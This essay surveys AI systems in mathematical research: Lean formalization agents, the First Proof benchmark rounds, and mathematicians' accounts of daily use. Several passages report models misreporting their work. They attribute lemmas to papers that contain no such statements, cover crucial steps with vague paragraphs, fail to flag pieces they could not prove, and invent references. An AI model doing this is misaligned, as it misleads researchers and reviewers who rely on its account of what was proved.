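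*MathCoPilot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Hilbert, which tries a direct formal proof first. If Lean rejects the proof, Hilbert goes back to ordinary language, breaks the goal into smaller ones and starts again on each. The paper's own system, also called MathCoPilot, leaves more of the decisions to a mathematician. It proposes several strategies, the mathematician picks and edits one, and the system turns that strategy into a flowchart of lemmas. If a node is too hard, the mathematician can ask for a separate blueprint for it, and can do the same for nodes within that blueprint, to any depth.

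*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more autonomous pair of systems, Rethlas and Archon. Rethlas looks for a proof in ordinary language, and Archon turns it into Lean.

Archon begins by splitting the written proof into files and stating each theorem with a "sorry" in place of its proof. Two agents then work in a loop. The Lean Agent tries to fill the gaps, and when it gets stuck it reports to the Plan Agent, which reconsiders the strategy and assigns a revised task. If the gaps are independent, several Lean Agents can work at once. Finally, the system confirms that no gap or extra axiom remains and tidies the code. Ju and colleagues separated the two roles because an agent with a long record of failed attempts at a lemma became less persistent, and the Plan Agent starts without that record.

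The main test was a question that D. D. Anderson asked in 2014. It concerns rings, which are systems with addition and multiplication, and their ideals. An ideal, such as the multiples of 6 among the whole numbers, is a set that contains the sum of any two of its members and every multiple of each. Roughly, a ring is *quasi-complete* if every shrinking sequence of ideals gets arbitrarily close to the set of elements they all share. It is *weakly* quasi-complete if this is true whenever the ideals share only zero. Anderson asked whether, for a standard class of rings, the weak property implies the strong one.

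Rethlas, which had a search engine covering 13.6 million mathematical statements, found a counterexample in about 45 minutes. It started from a known result that a ring is quasi-complete exactly when all its quotients are weakly quasi-complete. (A quotient treats some elements as zero, as arithmetic modulo p does with the multiples of p.) So it needed a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient that was not weakly quasi-complete. It drafted three plans for building one. Two failed, but while working on them, Rethlas came across a 2006 theorem by Jensen that led to a fourth plan, which worked. The theorem is not obviously related to the question, and Ju and colleagues think it would be very hard to find without expertise in the area.

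This modestly supports the discovery claim, since nobody gave Rethlas the split. It also fits Litt's picture of a new idea as a combination of known ones. The search engine did much of the work of finding the right known idea to add.

Archon then needed about 80 hours and 19,000 lines of code. Roughly 15,000 of those lines prove Jensen's theorem, which the written proof only cites. A decomposition that looks even on paper can therefore have one piece nearly four times as big as all the others together.

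### The gaps that Archon filled, and the one hint

For the Anderson proof, people downloaded some paywalled papers for Archon but gave it no mathematical help. Archon had to fill several kinds of gaps.

- *Missing arguments.* The written proof asserts that two descriptions of a ring agree, without showing that different elements stay different. Archon supplied this coefficient by coefficient.
- *Vague constructions.* The source papers say only to build a certain ring by an infinite recursion. Archon had to specify what each stage carries forward. Its first attempt assumed that any infinite set smaller than the set of real numbers is countable, which the standard axioms of mathematics don't establish. Archon traced later failures to this assumption and to another mistake, and rebuilt the construction over several sessions.
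- *Missing background.* One lemma relied on the theory of Krull domains, which mathlib lacks. Archon proved it with a criterion of Irving Kaplansky's that appears in none of the papers it was using.

In another project, Ju and colleagues tried Archon on proofs of two problems from First Proof, a set of ten research questions. Archon formalized one proof without help in 30 hours, at a cost of about $750. The other took 50 hours, cost about $1,200 and needed a hint. To show where the roots of a polynomial lie, Archon kept trying to use Rouché's theorem, a university-level result that mathlib lacks. The supervising mathematician eventually wrote "Use Vieta's formulas," and Archon finished the step within an hour.

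Vieta's formulas relate the coefficients of a polynomial to its roots. For x² − 5x + 6, which has roots 2 and 3, the 5 is their sum and the 6 is their product. Every serious olympiad contestant knows these formulas, and Archon could clearly use them too, but it had not tried them here. This illustrates the case against the discovery claim, although it happened only once in three projects, and elsewhere in the same proof Archon avoided another missing theorem without help.

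The sample was also favourable. Ju and colleagues left out five of the ten First Proof problems because mathlib didn't cover the background. They left out three more, which would have been a more interesting test, because much of the difficulty was in finding the right construction or algorithm.

### With and without an outline

If the hard part is finding how to split a proof into small tasks, a solver should do much better when somebody supplies the split. A few small comparisons have tested this directly.

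Ju and colleagues ran a comparison near the end of the Anderson proof, when three gaps remained. They copied the project and had Archon finish it twice, once with a mathematician's written outline of the missing argument and once without. Archon took 2 hours and 12 minutes with the outline and 3 hours and 43 minutes without it, about 70% longer. Even with the outline, it continued with Kaplansky's criterion instead of taking the suggested route, and borrowed only the intermediate results that were useful there. The time difference could be luck, since there was only one run of each kind. Archon also already had a workable route by then, so the outline was less useful than it might have been at the start.

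In a larger comparison, Zhang and colleagues had three language models attempt 21 problems, mostly undergraduate level, both by writing Lean directly and by first writing a proof in ordinary language. The models succeeded in 10 of 63 attempts when writing Lean directly and in 20 of 63 when they wrote the ordinary-language proof first. Because the models wrote those proofs themselves, the result measures the benefit of planning rather than the benefit of being given a plan.

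| Domain | Lean directly | Outline first |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiation | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Precalculus | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Algebra | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Multivariable calculus | 2 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Integrals | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Sequences and series | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Other | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

More than half of the gain comes from the three differentiation problems, so a different sample could easily have given a different total. In three of the seven domains, outlines made no difference. On one of the integrals, all three models identified the right method but left a "sorry" in the Lean file, so the obstacle was a routine step, at least in Lean.

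Splitting further can help with this. MathCoPilot solved 9 of 12 problems that the model GPT-5.4 had failed, and it solved a tenth problem after dividing the remaining difficulty into smaller lemmas. This is weaker evidence, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose problems that GPT-5.4 had failed, and a second attempt by any method might have solved some of them.

The tenth problem was also misstated. The benchmark gave −0.10e^(3.98x)/x as an approximation to an integral for large x, and its Lean version treated the rounded formula as exact in the limit. The exact exponent is about 3.9807, so by x = 10,000 the formula is wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. MathCoPilot proved the exact formula instead and showed separately that the rounded constants are close to the true ones.

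How someone states a problem can matter more than whether the solver has an outline. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two theorems about the accuracy of a numerical method for differential equations. Three models passed all six attempts when Claude Opus 4.7 had written the Lean statements, but only two of six when GPT-5.4 had. The failures came mostly from incompatibilities with the version of Lean, so the result is partly about software. Even the successful proofs assumed the deep facts of the theory, and Lean checked only that the conclusions follow from them.

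### Sphere packing: the definitions and the missing function

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved how densely equal balls can fill eight-dimensional space. She and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began to formalize the proof in Lean in 2024. Viazovska wrote the first blueprint, according to the maintainers of the Sphere Packing Project, and others revised it heavily. For one step they replaced her argument with a more algebraic one by Seewoo Lee, which looked easier to formalize.

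The definitions needed similar choices. Viazovska's proof uses integrals along paths in the complex plane, and on paper it doesn't matter which paths. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that the choice mattered in Lean because Mathlib had the theorem they needed only for rectangles. They therefore defined the integrals along paths with right-angled corners, a decision nobody could have inferred from the published proof.

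After almost two years, the project had about 20,000 lines. Gauss, an AI system from Math, Inc., then completed the proof in five days, bringing the total to 80,000 lines. A later pass cut this to 60,000. Hariharan and colleagues point out that Gauss worked directly from their blueprint and definitions.

This groundwork looks less essential in light of the 24-dimensional case. Math, Inc. (2026) reports that Gauss formalized it in two weeks, starting from only the original paper and searching the literature where necessary. The formalization took around 120,000 lines, according to Scientific American. The two cases share much of their theory, so the work on dimension 8 may have helped. But nobody wrote a blueprint for dimension 24, so machines can evidently choose definitions good enough to finish a proof.

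It is less certain whether people will want to reuse those definitions. In dimension 8, Gauss introduced many small definitions that a person would have left out, and it proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 as separate results. Gauss is probably not unusual in this, judging by *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026), an analysis of nine Lean projects.

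The history of the theorem is more relevant to the discovery claim than its formalization. In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies proved that a certain kind of function gives an upper limit on the density of any packing. The function must not be zero everywhere, it must be zero or negative at every point at least 1 away from the origin, and its Fourier transform must never be negative. The limit is the volume of a ball of radius 1/2 multiplied by the ratio of the function's value at the origin to its transform's value there. In eight dimensions that volume is π⁴/6144, and the best known packing has density π⁴/384, which is 16 times as large. A function with a ratio of exactly 16 would therefore prove that no packing is denser.

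From then on, the decomposition of the eight-dimensional problem lacked only one substantial piece, a function. The problem of finding it was fully stated and short enough for an exam paper, but solving it took another 13 years and Viazovska's use of modular forms, a tool from number theory. Gauss did not have to find the function because the blueprint included its formula.

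## First Proof: lemmas taken from mathematicians' unpublished work

First Proof, which supplied two of Archon's test problems, gives AI systems the statements of lemmas from its mathematicians' own unpublished research. The mathematicians withhold their proofs, whereas a blueprint already includes the proof. This is the most direct test so far of whether systems that win contest medals can prove the pieces of a research problem after a person has divided it up. The project held three rounds in 2026, in February, June and October, each with ten questions.

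### Ten questions in February

Eleven mathematicians organized the February round, and ten of them contributed one question each. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that every question came up in its contributor's research and that the contributor had a proof of about five pages or less. Most are lemmas from larger works whose main results the organizers thought were beyond current AI systems. The organizers add that identifying such a lemma as a crucial step takes significant effort, and that the models did not have to do this. Kolda, in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, describes the ten as specialist problems that would normally need at least a graduate student who knows the area.

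The contributors chose results whose proofs had never appeared online or in talks, to keep the answers out of training data. They tried about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI, with data sharing switched off, and kept only those for which the models found no earlier answer. They posted their proofs encrypted and released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions. One proof had partly leaked, because Martin Hairer had once put a very short sketch of the argument on a personal homepage. ChatGPT found the sketch and cited it as a detailed proof.

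During that week, anyone could try the questions with any AI system. The AI was supposed to do the mathematics alone, but the organizers didn't enforce this or formally grade the answers. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organizers soon found that some answers were nearly impossible to check, and that it could be hard to tell how much mathematicians had guided the work.

The organizers also ran their own tests on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and each contributor judged the answers to their own question. The models answered two of the ten correctly. They came close on a third, in algebraic topology, where they stated essentially the right theorem but garbled parts of the proof.

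OpenAI's own entry did better. OpenAI believes at least five of its ten answers have a high chance of being correct. It had thought the same of a sixth until the official commentary and other people's analysis changed its mind. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, the entry came from a "chaotic sprint" in which people prompted the model in ways that broke the rules, so it was not a clean test of autonomy. Google's system Aletheia produced two answers to another question, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) judges one of them valid. If these assessments are right, AI systems answered at least six of the ten questions, some of them with human help.

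### One question the public models answered, and one they didn't

Tamara Kolda's question, one of the two successes, involves filling gaps in a large table. For example, a table might have 1,000 rows and a million columns, with only 100,000 of its billion entries known. One way to fill the gaps is to look for a simple pattern that fits the known entries. Here the pattern is a product of three matrices (grids of numbers), K, W and Z, and only W is unknown. If the pattern has 10 components, W contains 10,000 numbers, and solving for them with a standard method takes about a trillion operations.

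Kolda asked how to do this faster with conjugate gradients, a textbook procedure that starts from a guess for W and repeatedly improves it. Each step involves multiplying the current guess by K and Z, and Kolda ruled out any calculation that runs through all billion entries.

The shortcut is to multiply K by W first, which gives a small table with 1,000 rows and 10 columns. Computing the pattern's value at any one known entry then takes only 10 multiplications, and the unknown entries can be skipped. A similar calculation in reverse completes the step. In this example, each improvement takes about 22 million multiplications, compared with about 20 billion for the whole table.

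The best AI answer needed fewer operations than Kolda's own solution because it used an idea that Kolda hadn't seen and found obvious in hindsight. A web search then found the main idea in an existing paper, which the AI had not cited. The model had probably applied a known trick that Kolda didn't know, which is useful but requires very little invention.

The public models failed to answer Lauren Williams's question, and it isn't among the five that OpenAI probably solved. It concerns Markov chains, systems that hop at random between states with fixed probabilities. In the long run, a typical chain spends a definite share of its time in each state. Williams specified the shares, as ratios of certain polynomials, and asked for hopping probabilities that produce them. She ruled out trivial answers, which write the hopping probabilities in terms of those polynomials.

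The best answer used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard recipe that does this. Suppose there are two states, X and Y, and the chain should spend a quarter of its time in X and three quarters in Y. Under the recipe, the chain moves from X to Y every time, and from Y to X with probability 1/3. Moves in the two directions are then equally common, because 1/4 × 1 = 3/4 × 1/3, so the shares don't change. But 1/3 is just the ratio of the two required shares. The recipe works for any shares, so it doesn't help explain these particular polynomials. In other attempts, the models replaced the polynomials with an equivalent formula, or answered an easier question that Williams and two co-authors had already settled.

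A good answer would have been a natural hopping rule that produces the right shares. The solver has to invent that rule before there is anything to prove, so the task is more like finding Viazovska's function than proving Lemma A.

Shmuel Weinberger asked whether a certain kind of geometric space can exist. The models tried to rule it out using only two general properties of such spaces. Weinberger points out that a known construction has both properties, so an argument based on them alone would also rule out something that exists. One check against that example would have shown that the argument could not work, and early tests like this make a search manageable. Aletheia gave a valid answer to this question, so it must have used more than those two properties.

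### The June round: four systems and 39 answers

For the second round, the organizers ran all the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten problems, four systems and 39 graded answers. One answer is missing because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. Each system had 24 hours to work on the problems without further input. Thirty specialists refereed the answers, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them.

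An answer passed if the verdict was "essentially flawless" or "minor revisions". A mathematical error counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

These problems were harder than what specialists usually call a routine step. The organizers had asked for lemmas that need a nonstandard insight and have a proof of at most eight pages. Several strong models had already failed on all ten with a 30-minute limit. The organizers also dropped two candidates because a model found that they followed quickly from the literature. Ordinary research presumably contains many lemmas like those two, so a mathematician who used these systems every day would probably see a higher success rate than the referees did.

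Three of the four systems were *harnesses*, software that calls a model many times and checks its work. ProofCouncil, from a team mostly at ETH Zurich, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
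| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer, but no single system passed more than six, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading the seven as a 70% score. Momus's team reported that technical faults corrupted its run, so its result is a poor guide to the underlying model's ability. ChatGPT on its own passed five problems at about $23 each. ProofCouncil passed six, including the four of those five that it had a chance to answer, at 27 times ChatGPT's total cost.

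Referees don't always agree about proofs like these. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a benchmark built from the June answers. The benchmark leaves out one error-prone system and includes only answers on which the referees agreed, which reduced about 30 answers to 16. Some disagreements were probably only about whether an answer was flawless or needed small repairs.

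Nature reported that the systems did not match the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians, but no mathematician took the test. Different people had solved each problem, in their own specialities and at their own pace, and it is doubtful that any one of them could have solved six of the ten in a day.

### Where the wrong answers went wrong

A problem from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov is elementary enough to follow closely. Suppose non-negative weights add up to 1, and each is included independently with probability p. On average, the included weights add up to p. For which values of p is the chance of reaching that average at least p, whatever the weights are?

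Some values of p fail. If p = 0.6 and there are two weights of 1/2, the total reaches 0.6 only when both are included, which has probability 0.36. If p = 0.4 and there are three weights of 1/3, the total reaches 0.4 only when at least two are included, which has probability 0.352. Examples like these eliminate every value of p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1.

The value 1/3 itself works, and the proof is short. Colour each weight red, green or blue at random. The three colours' totals add up to 1, so at least one colour has a total of 1/3 or more. By symmetry, red has such a total with probability at least 1/3. The red weights are a random selection in which each weight appears with probability 1/3, as in the problem. The same argument with more colours works for 1/4, 1/5 and so on.

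Each of these steps is about the size of a contest problem. The hard part is the values of p in between, such as 0.3. Milojević and Sudakov's main idea was to connect the problem to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. The conjecture is that if n numbers have a non-negative sum, and n is at least 4k, then at least a fraction k/n of the groups of k numbers also have a non-negative sum. If n weights add up to 1, subtracting their average, 1/n, from each gives numbers that sum to zero. A group of k of these numbers has a non-negative sum exactly when its original weights add up to at least k/n. So the conjecture is nearly the same statement as the original problem with p = k/n, except that it always selects exactly k weights. From a partial result on the conjecture, Milojević and Sudakov deduced that every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ works. They suspect that proving this for every p up to 1/3 could be about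 as hard as the conjecture itself.

None of the four systems made this connection. ProofCouncil proved the cases 1/k, found the counterexamples, and added an apparently new family of values, 2/k for k of at least 6. The referees passed its answer. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT claimed to have proved every case up to 1/3. Both relied on two lemmas that they attributed to the literature, but the referees could not find them there. One of the UCLA lemmas is false. ChatGPT's version would imply a form of another open conjecture, which is probably at least as hard as the one that Milojević and Sudakov used. The rest of ChatGPT's argument appears to be correct.

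ChatGPT had therefore broken the result into lemmas that would imply it, but one lemma contained nearly all the difficulty. Its other four failures follow the same pattern.

- *Metric geometry.* It quoted a theorem by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The theorem was essentially the problem itself, and the paper that it cited contains no such statement.
- *Random differential equations.* It identified the key point and then settled it by misquoting a known result, which holds almost everywhere, as if it held everywhere.
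- *Tropical geometry.* It spent a long time on easy material and covered the crucial step with a vague paragraph and irrelevant citations.
- *Von Neumann algebras.* It had a workable strategy but cited a paper in place of the main technical argument, without explaining how to apply it.

The organizers noticed that answers from across the systems often treated routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. This is fairly good evidence that proving the pieces of a problem and finding the split are hard to separate, because a lemma with an eight-page proof has to be split again. The systems could usually propose a split, but they were much worse at identifying when it left a piece they could not prove, or at reporting this. On the metric geometry problem, though, ProofCouncil made some real progress, reduced the rest to a complicated inequality and made clear that it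 had not proved the main result.

Checking a plausible false proof also takes time. The referees thought the error about differential equations would be hard for a non-expert to find. Someone who used ChatGPT for the ten problems would have paid $117 and then needed specialists to identify which five answers to trust.

### October: nine out of ten

The third round allowed proofs of up to 12 pages and penalized wrong answers. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, with zero for a blank answer. According to First Proof's press release (2026), ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, answered nine of the ten problems correctly, and GPT-6 Astra alone answered seven. Every problem had a correct answer from at least one system. The cost had fallen to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

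*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the other three systems did worse. MerLean got four problems right. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as one of MerLean's base models too, so a harness evidently doesn't always help. Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. Humanize, which runs on a Chinese model that anyone can download, got none right.

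First Proof counts the October scores as a two-problem improvement for both ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model. (ProofCouncil's June score was six, so this seems to include the problem it lost to the server errors.) With ten problems a round, a difference of two could easily be luck, and *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed. Still, nine out of ten is a high score on lemmas that specialists had to work out themselves, and it is strong evidence that the best systems can now prove most pieces of this size.

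### The work that came before the lemma

For five of the June problems, the contributors said roughly how long the work had taken them.

| Problem | Time reported | Passing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology (Sarkar) | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory (Kalociński and Slaman) | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry (Guth) | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
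| Random differential equations (Butkovsky, Mattingly and Zambotti) | 4 to 5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory (Greene and McCoy) | 4 to 5 months | 2 of 3 |

Sucharit Sarkar's problem is the only one of the five close to contest length, and the only one of the ten that all four systems solved. Otherwise, the time a problem had taken a human was a poor predictor of how well the systems did. A problem that had taken months got two flawless answers, while no system made substantial progress on one that had taken Guth the equivalent of three or four full days.

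The times differ partly because they include different kinds of work. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent a summer on a larger question, the Neumann–Zagier conjecture, and proved only a special case. Three years later they tried again for a few weeks and realized they could prove something stronger. Their 4 to 5 months include working out what they could prove, whereas the AI systems received the finished statement.

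Sarkar's problem is whether a certain space is *contractible*, meaning it can shrink continuously to a point within itself. Sarkar and two co-authors took about an hour to prove a weaker property. They then spent two or three hours trying to extend the proof before looking for a counterexample, which they found immediately. ProofCouncil's counterexample was a space equivalent to the surface of a sphere, which can't shrink to a point in this way. But the question included the definition of the space, and Sarkar says that the novelty lies in that definition and that the space's properties are fairly easy to deduce once one understands it.

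Richard Schwartz spent about four years, on and off, on a famous problem about the shortest paper Möbius band. For First Proof, Schwartz restated the problem for a different kind of map so that nobody could just quote the published theorem. Schwartz predicted that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the new version fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. Three systems passed, all by translating Schwartz's published proof into the new setting, and two of them never cited the paper.

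The best counterexample to this pattern is ProofCouncil's answer on random differential equations. The contributors had needed some people with an idea for the overall proof and others who knew how to get the necessary estimates. ProofCouncil found a different argument, which used one of the same technical tools in another way and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees called it essentially flawless. Nobody had split the problem up this way for the system, so its answer supports the discovery claim for a proof of a few pages, on a question that specialists had already made precise and knew how to answer.

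The three rounds don't test the earlier stages of research, in which mathematicians choose a question or invent a definition. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure those stages.

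## What mathematicians report from daily use

The best AI systems can now prove most lemmas of the kind that First Proof collects. If most of research consists of proving such lemmas, mathematicians who use AI every day should already be working several times faster. Some believe they are, while others put the gain at 15% or less, but almost nobody has measured it.

### Literature, code and examples

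In 2025, AI mostly helped mathematicians with work other than proofs. *The Social Proof*, which appeared that December, draws on interviews with 30 mathematicians over twelve months. They ranged from PhD students to emeritus professors and worked in fields from probability to algebraic geometry. Many questions were about particular occasions, such as the last lemma they had to look up or the last task that seemed tedious enough for a machine, so the answers are probably more reliable than general opinions about AI.

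The interviewees used AI to search the literature, write code and prepare documents in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics. Some also used it to prove small technical lemmas. Their main complaints were invented citations and the chat format. Thomas Leblé, of the French research agency CNRS, said that every small correction makes a chatbot produce new text, which he has to check again. Thomas Bitoun, who works in Shanghai, had asked experts in vain for the source of a statement attributed to Jean-Pierre Serre. Google's Gemini found it, but the same answer also included an invented reference.

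There are no figures for how many of the 30 did each kind of work. But the interviewer concluded that proving is only a small part of the job, and that mathematicians spend most of their time searching, testing ideas, talking to others and deciding what is worth pursuing. If that is right, the share claim is false as it stands, because little of this work resembles a contest problem. AI could still save a lot of time, since some of the other work, such as searching, is routine too.

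Aaron Pixton of the University of Michigan reported a similar split between tasks in his August 2025 notes, *Large Language Models in Math* (Pixton, 2025). He found language models helpful for writing code to test examples, finding papers and LaTeX, but unhelpful for proving things, reading papers and learning mathematics. His explanation was that AI is most useful when its output is easy to check. You can see whether a diagram looks right, but any line of an AI proof may be wrong. In one proof he saw, the model treated odd and even n separately and then, in the even case, wrote "Since n/2 is odd", which is false for n = 4.

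Pixton's best example of a literature search involved spanning trees. A spanning tree of a network is a set of links that connects every point without forming a loop, so a triangle has three. Pixton suspected that every connected network has a natural vector space whose dimension is the network's number of spanning trees. Such a construction is hard to find by keyword without knowing what other people call it. A model suggested a few papers, which included exactly what he wanted.

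At the international congress in July 2026, the use of AI that mathematicians most often described to Understanding AI was learning techniques from unfamiliar areas. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, used to face 500-page textbooks without knowing whether they would apply to his research. AI now points him to the results he needs.

AI help can also be worth more than the hours it saves. In *Use of AI in mathematical research* (May 2026), a guide for students, Etingof points out that mathematicians constantly weigh how useful a step might be against how much work it would take. They skip many computations that could have been illuminating, and AI makes more of these worth doing. Andrew Sutherland, who wrote parts of the guide, adds that generating examples, including writing and running the code, might once have been a whole research project.

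### Technical lemmas

*The Social Proof* describes a technical lemma as a statement, within a larger theory, that a graduate student from a neighbouring field could understand. This is close to what the optimists mean by a contest-sized piece.

Timothy Gowers gave a well-known example in late 2025. In the middle of a proof, he identified a statement that looked true and would be useful, and asked GPT-5 about it instead of trying to prove it himself. GPT-5 gave a proof in about 20 seconds, using a lemma he had never heard of because the statement was slightly outside his main areas. He was confident he would have eventually found a proof himself, in perhaps an hour, though he stressed that this estimate was very rough.

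If the one-hour estimate is right, AI was about 180 times faster, but only on one small step. A project of 100 eight-hour days takes 800 hours, so filling the 80% in Tao's estimate would take 640 such lemmas at an hour each. Gowers also chose which statement to prove himself. His story is good evidence that AI can prove small steps like this one, but not that research consists mostly of such steps.

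Two machine learning theorists offer a better case for the share claim. In *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, which Amazon Science published in March, Kearns and Roth (2026) describe writing a 50-page paper in three weeks in the summer of 2025, which they think would normally have taken months. They already knew the outline of the proofs. A typical prompt stated what they believed and which fact the proof should use, and the AI wrote out a precise theorem and a proof. It also proved a simple lemma they hadn't known, which shortened one of their main arguments.

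If "months" means three, Kearns and Roth worked about four times faster with the AI, so filling in the details would have taken at least three quarters of the time without it. But this covers only the work they did after they had the outline. They also estimate that about three quarters of the AI's proofs were right.

In *Large Language Models in Math*, an update from August 2026, Pixton doubts that AI speeds up his research by more than about 15%. Coding and literature searches are much quicker with AI, but they never took up much of his time. His main bottleneck is how well he understands the mathematics, which depends largely on how long he has spent thinking about it.

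One mathematician asks models about lemmas, mostly to find out whether he is missing something simple. He first has to write a self-contained description of the question, and doing so often clarifies it enough that he no longer needs the AI. A serious answer can then take up to three hours. Many of his research problems also involve finding a good formula or a nice description of some object, and models seem to have more trouble with these than with proving or disproving a lemma.

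By the speed-up formula, a gain of 15% means that AI saves Pixton about 13% of his working time. If the tasks it helps with now take no time at all, they used to take up 13% of it. If they take half as long as before, they used to take up 26%. Both figures are far below 80%, but they probably understate the routine share, because they leave out any routine lemmas that models could not yet prove in a form worth reading.

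Some mathematicians also choose to give AI less of their work than they could. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and early October 2026 for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*. One respondent used AI for technical lemmas "more than I would like" and suspected that it could solve entire research problems, but did not ask it to, preferring to guide the proof and let AI fill in the details. Reports of how people use AI may therefore understate what it can do.

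### Eight results from Prague

Bolzano is an AI system that a group at Charles University in Prague uses for research. In each round, several prover agents work on a problem in parallel. A verifier agent checks their work and decides what goes into a shared set of notes, and a third kind of agent writes a summary. The user can give new instructions between rounds.

*Bolzano* (Balko, Grebík and colleagues, April 2026) reports eight results and records who did what for each. It uses a scale that other researchers devised for Google's Aletheia. *Primarily human* means people did most of the work and the AI's part was secondary, *collaboration* means both made substantial contributions, and *autonomous* means the AI did essentially all of the mathematics.

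| Question | Grade | Novelty | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two standards for judging a heap, a way of storing data, equivalent? | Primarily human | Publishable | The original proof |
| Can one search for a collision replace several, each depending on the last? | Collaboration | Publishable | The question, then a new strategy |
| Is a method of checking many polynomial values at once secure? | Collaboration | Publishable | The method and a proof of a simpler case |
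| What does it cost to interleave two sequences of searches in a tree? | Autonomous | Publishable | The question |
| How hard is it to find the nearest equilibrium in a model of opinions? | Autonomous | Publishable | The question, with a small error that Bolzano corrected |
| How many outcomes must an approximate equilibrium mix in a large game? | Autonomous | Publishable | The question and the direction of the proof |
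| Is a conjecture about dividing up a set true? | Autonomous | Minor | The question |
| Can one tile cover the plane in a certain irregular way? | Autonomous | Minor | The question |

The grade for the result about games looks generous, because a researcher pointed out the direction of the proof, which is arguably the choice of route. If that result isn't counted as autonomous, the total falls from five of the eight to four. Balko and colleagues admit that it is hard to separate the human contribution from the AI's, and that even picking the right problem takes skill. The eight results were also selected because they were successes, so they don't show how often Bolzano fails.

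The collision problem has the clearest division of labour. Bolzano supplied the central object and nearly all the details, and a researcher changed the approach. A collision is a pair of inputs for which a function gives the same output. Bolzano invented a task in which finding one collision depends on having found another, and tried to show that no single search could replace the two. After four rounds its proof was still flawed. The researcher then told it to abandon its case analysis and show instead that there would almost certainly be "useless" collisions, which don't reveal a solution. Four rounds later the proof was mostly complete.

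The conjecture about dividing up a set puts a condition on several functions at once. Bolzano found that with three or more functions, one can meet the condition trivially and leave the others unrestricted. It used this to build a counterexample, which answered the question, then went further by proposing a condition on each pair of functions and proving a corrected version. Litt had not yet seen AI produce a new and interesting definition. Bolzano's pairwise condition is certainly a new definition, but the Prague group rates the novelty of the whole result as minor.

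### Five results about Banach spaces

In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (July 2026), Acuaviva and Acuaviva credit ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with the key ideas and proofs for five results about Banach spaces, which are spaces, often with infinitely many dimensions, in which every vector has a length. They and two other specialists chose the problems, and wanted ones hard enough that a solution would be a real advance.

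- *Separated vectors* (proposed by Tomasz Kania). Does every infinite-dimensional complex space contain an endless sequence of vectors of length 1, any two of which are more than 1 apart by some fixed margin, even after rotating one by a complex number? Yes.
- *Algebras of operators* (Kania). Can every algebra of a certain general type arise from the operators on some Banach space if one ignores those that are "compact", or small in a technical sense? No.
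- *Operators and their adjoints* (Kevin Beanland). If the target space is not too large, does an operator have one smallness property exactly when its adjoint, a kind of mirror image, has a related one? Yes.
- *Factorization* (Beanland). Can every operator of a certain kind, into a space with a system of coordinates, pass through an especially well-behaved space that has coordinates too? Yes.
- *Splitting a function space* (Antonio Acuaviva). Whenever a particular space of functions splits into two parts, does one part have the same structure as the whole? Yes.

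The first question is easy in the most familiar infinite-dimensional space, where vectors are infinite lists of numbers and length is the square root of the sum of squares. Any two vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere are √2, or about 1.41, apart, and rotating one of them doesn't change this. The theorem is difficult because it has to cover every space, including very strange ones.

The AI's proofs for the first four problems were essentially correct. Acuaviva and Acuaviva fixed small errors and wrong attributions, and checked steps described as "immediate" in the proofs. They don't use the Prague group's grades, but by those grades these four would probably count as autonomous.

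The fifth would be an unusual collaboration. The AI had the right overall structure and most of the details, but it only sketched some parts and used terms before defining them. The human authors reorganized and completed the argument, which takes about 50 pages in the final version. Yu Deng had predicted that people would supply the frameworks and AI some of the technical details, but here the AI chose the approach and people did much of the work of finishing it.

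### Who chose the strategy

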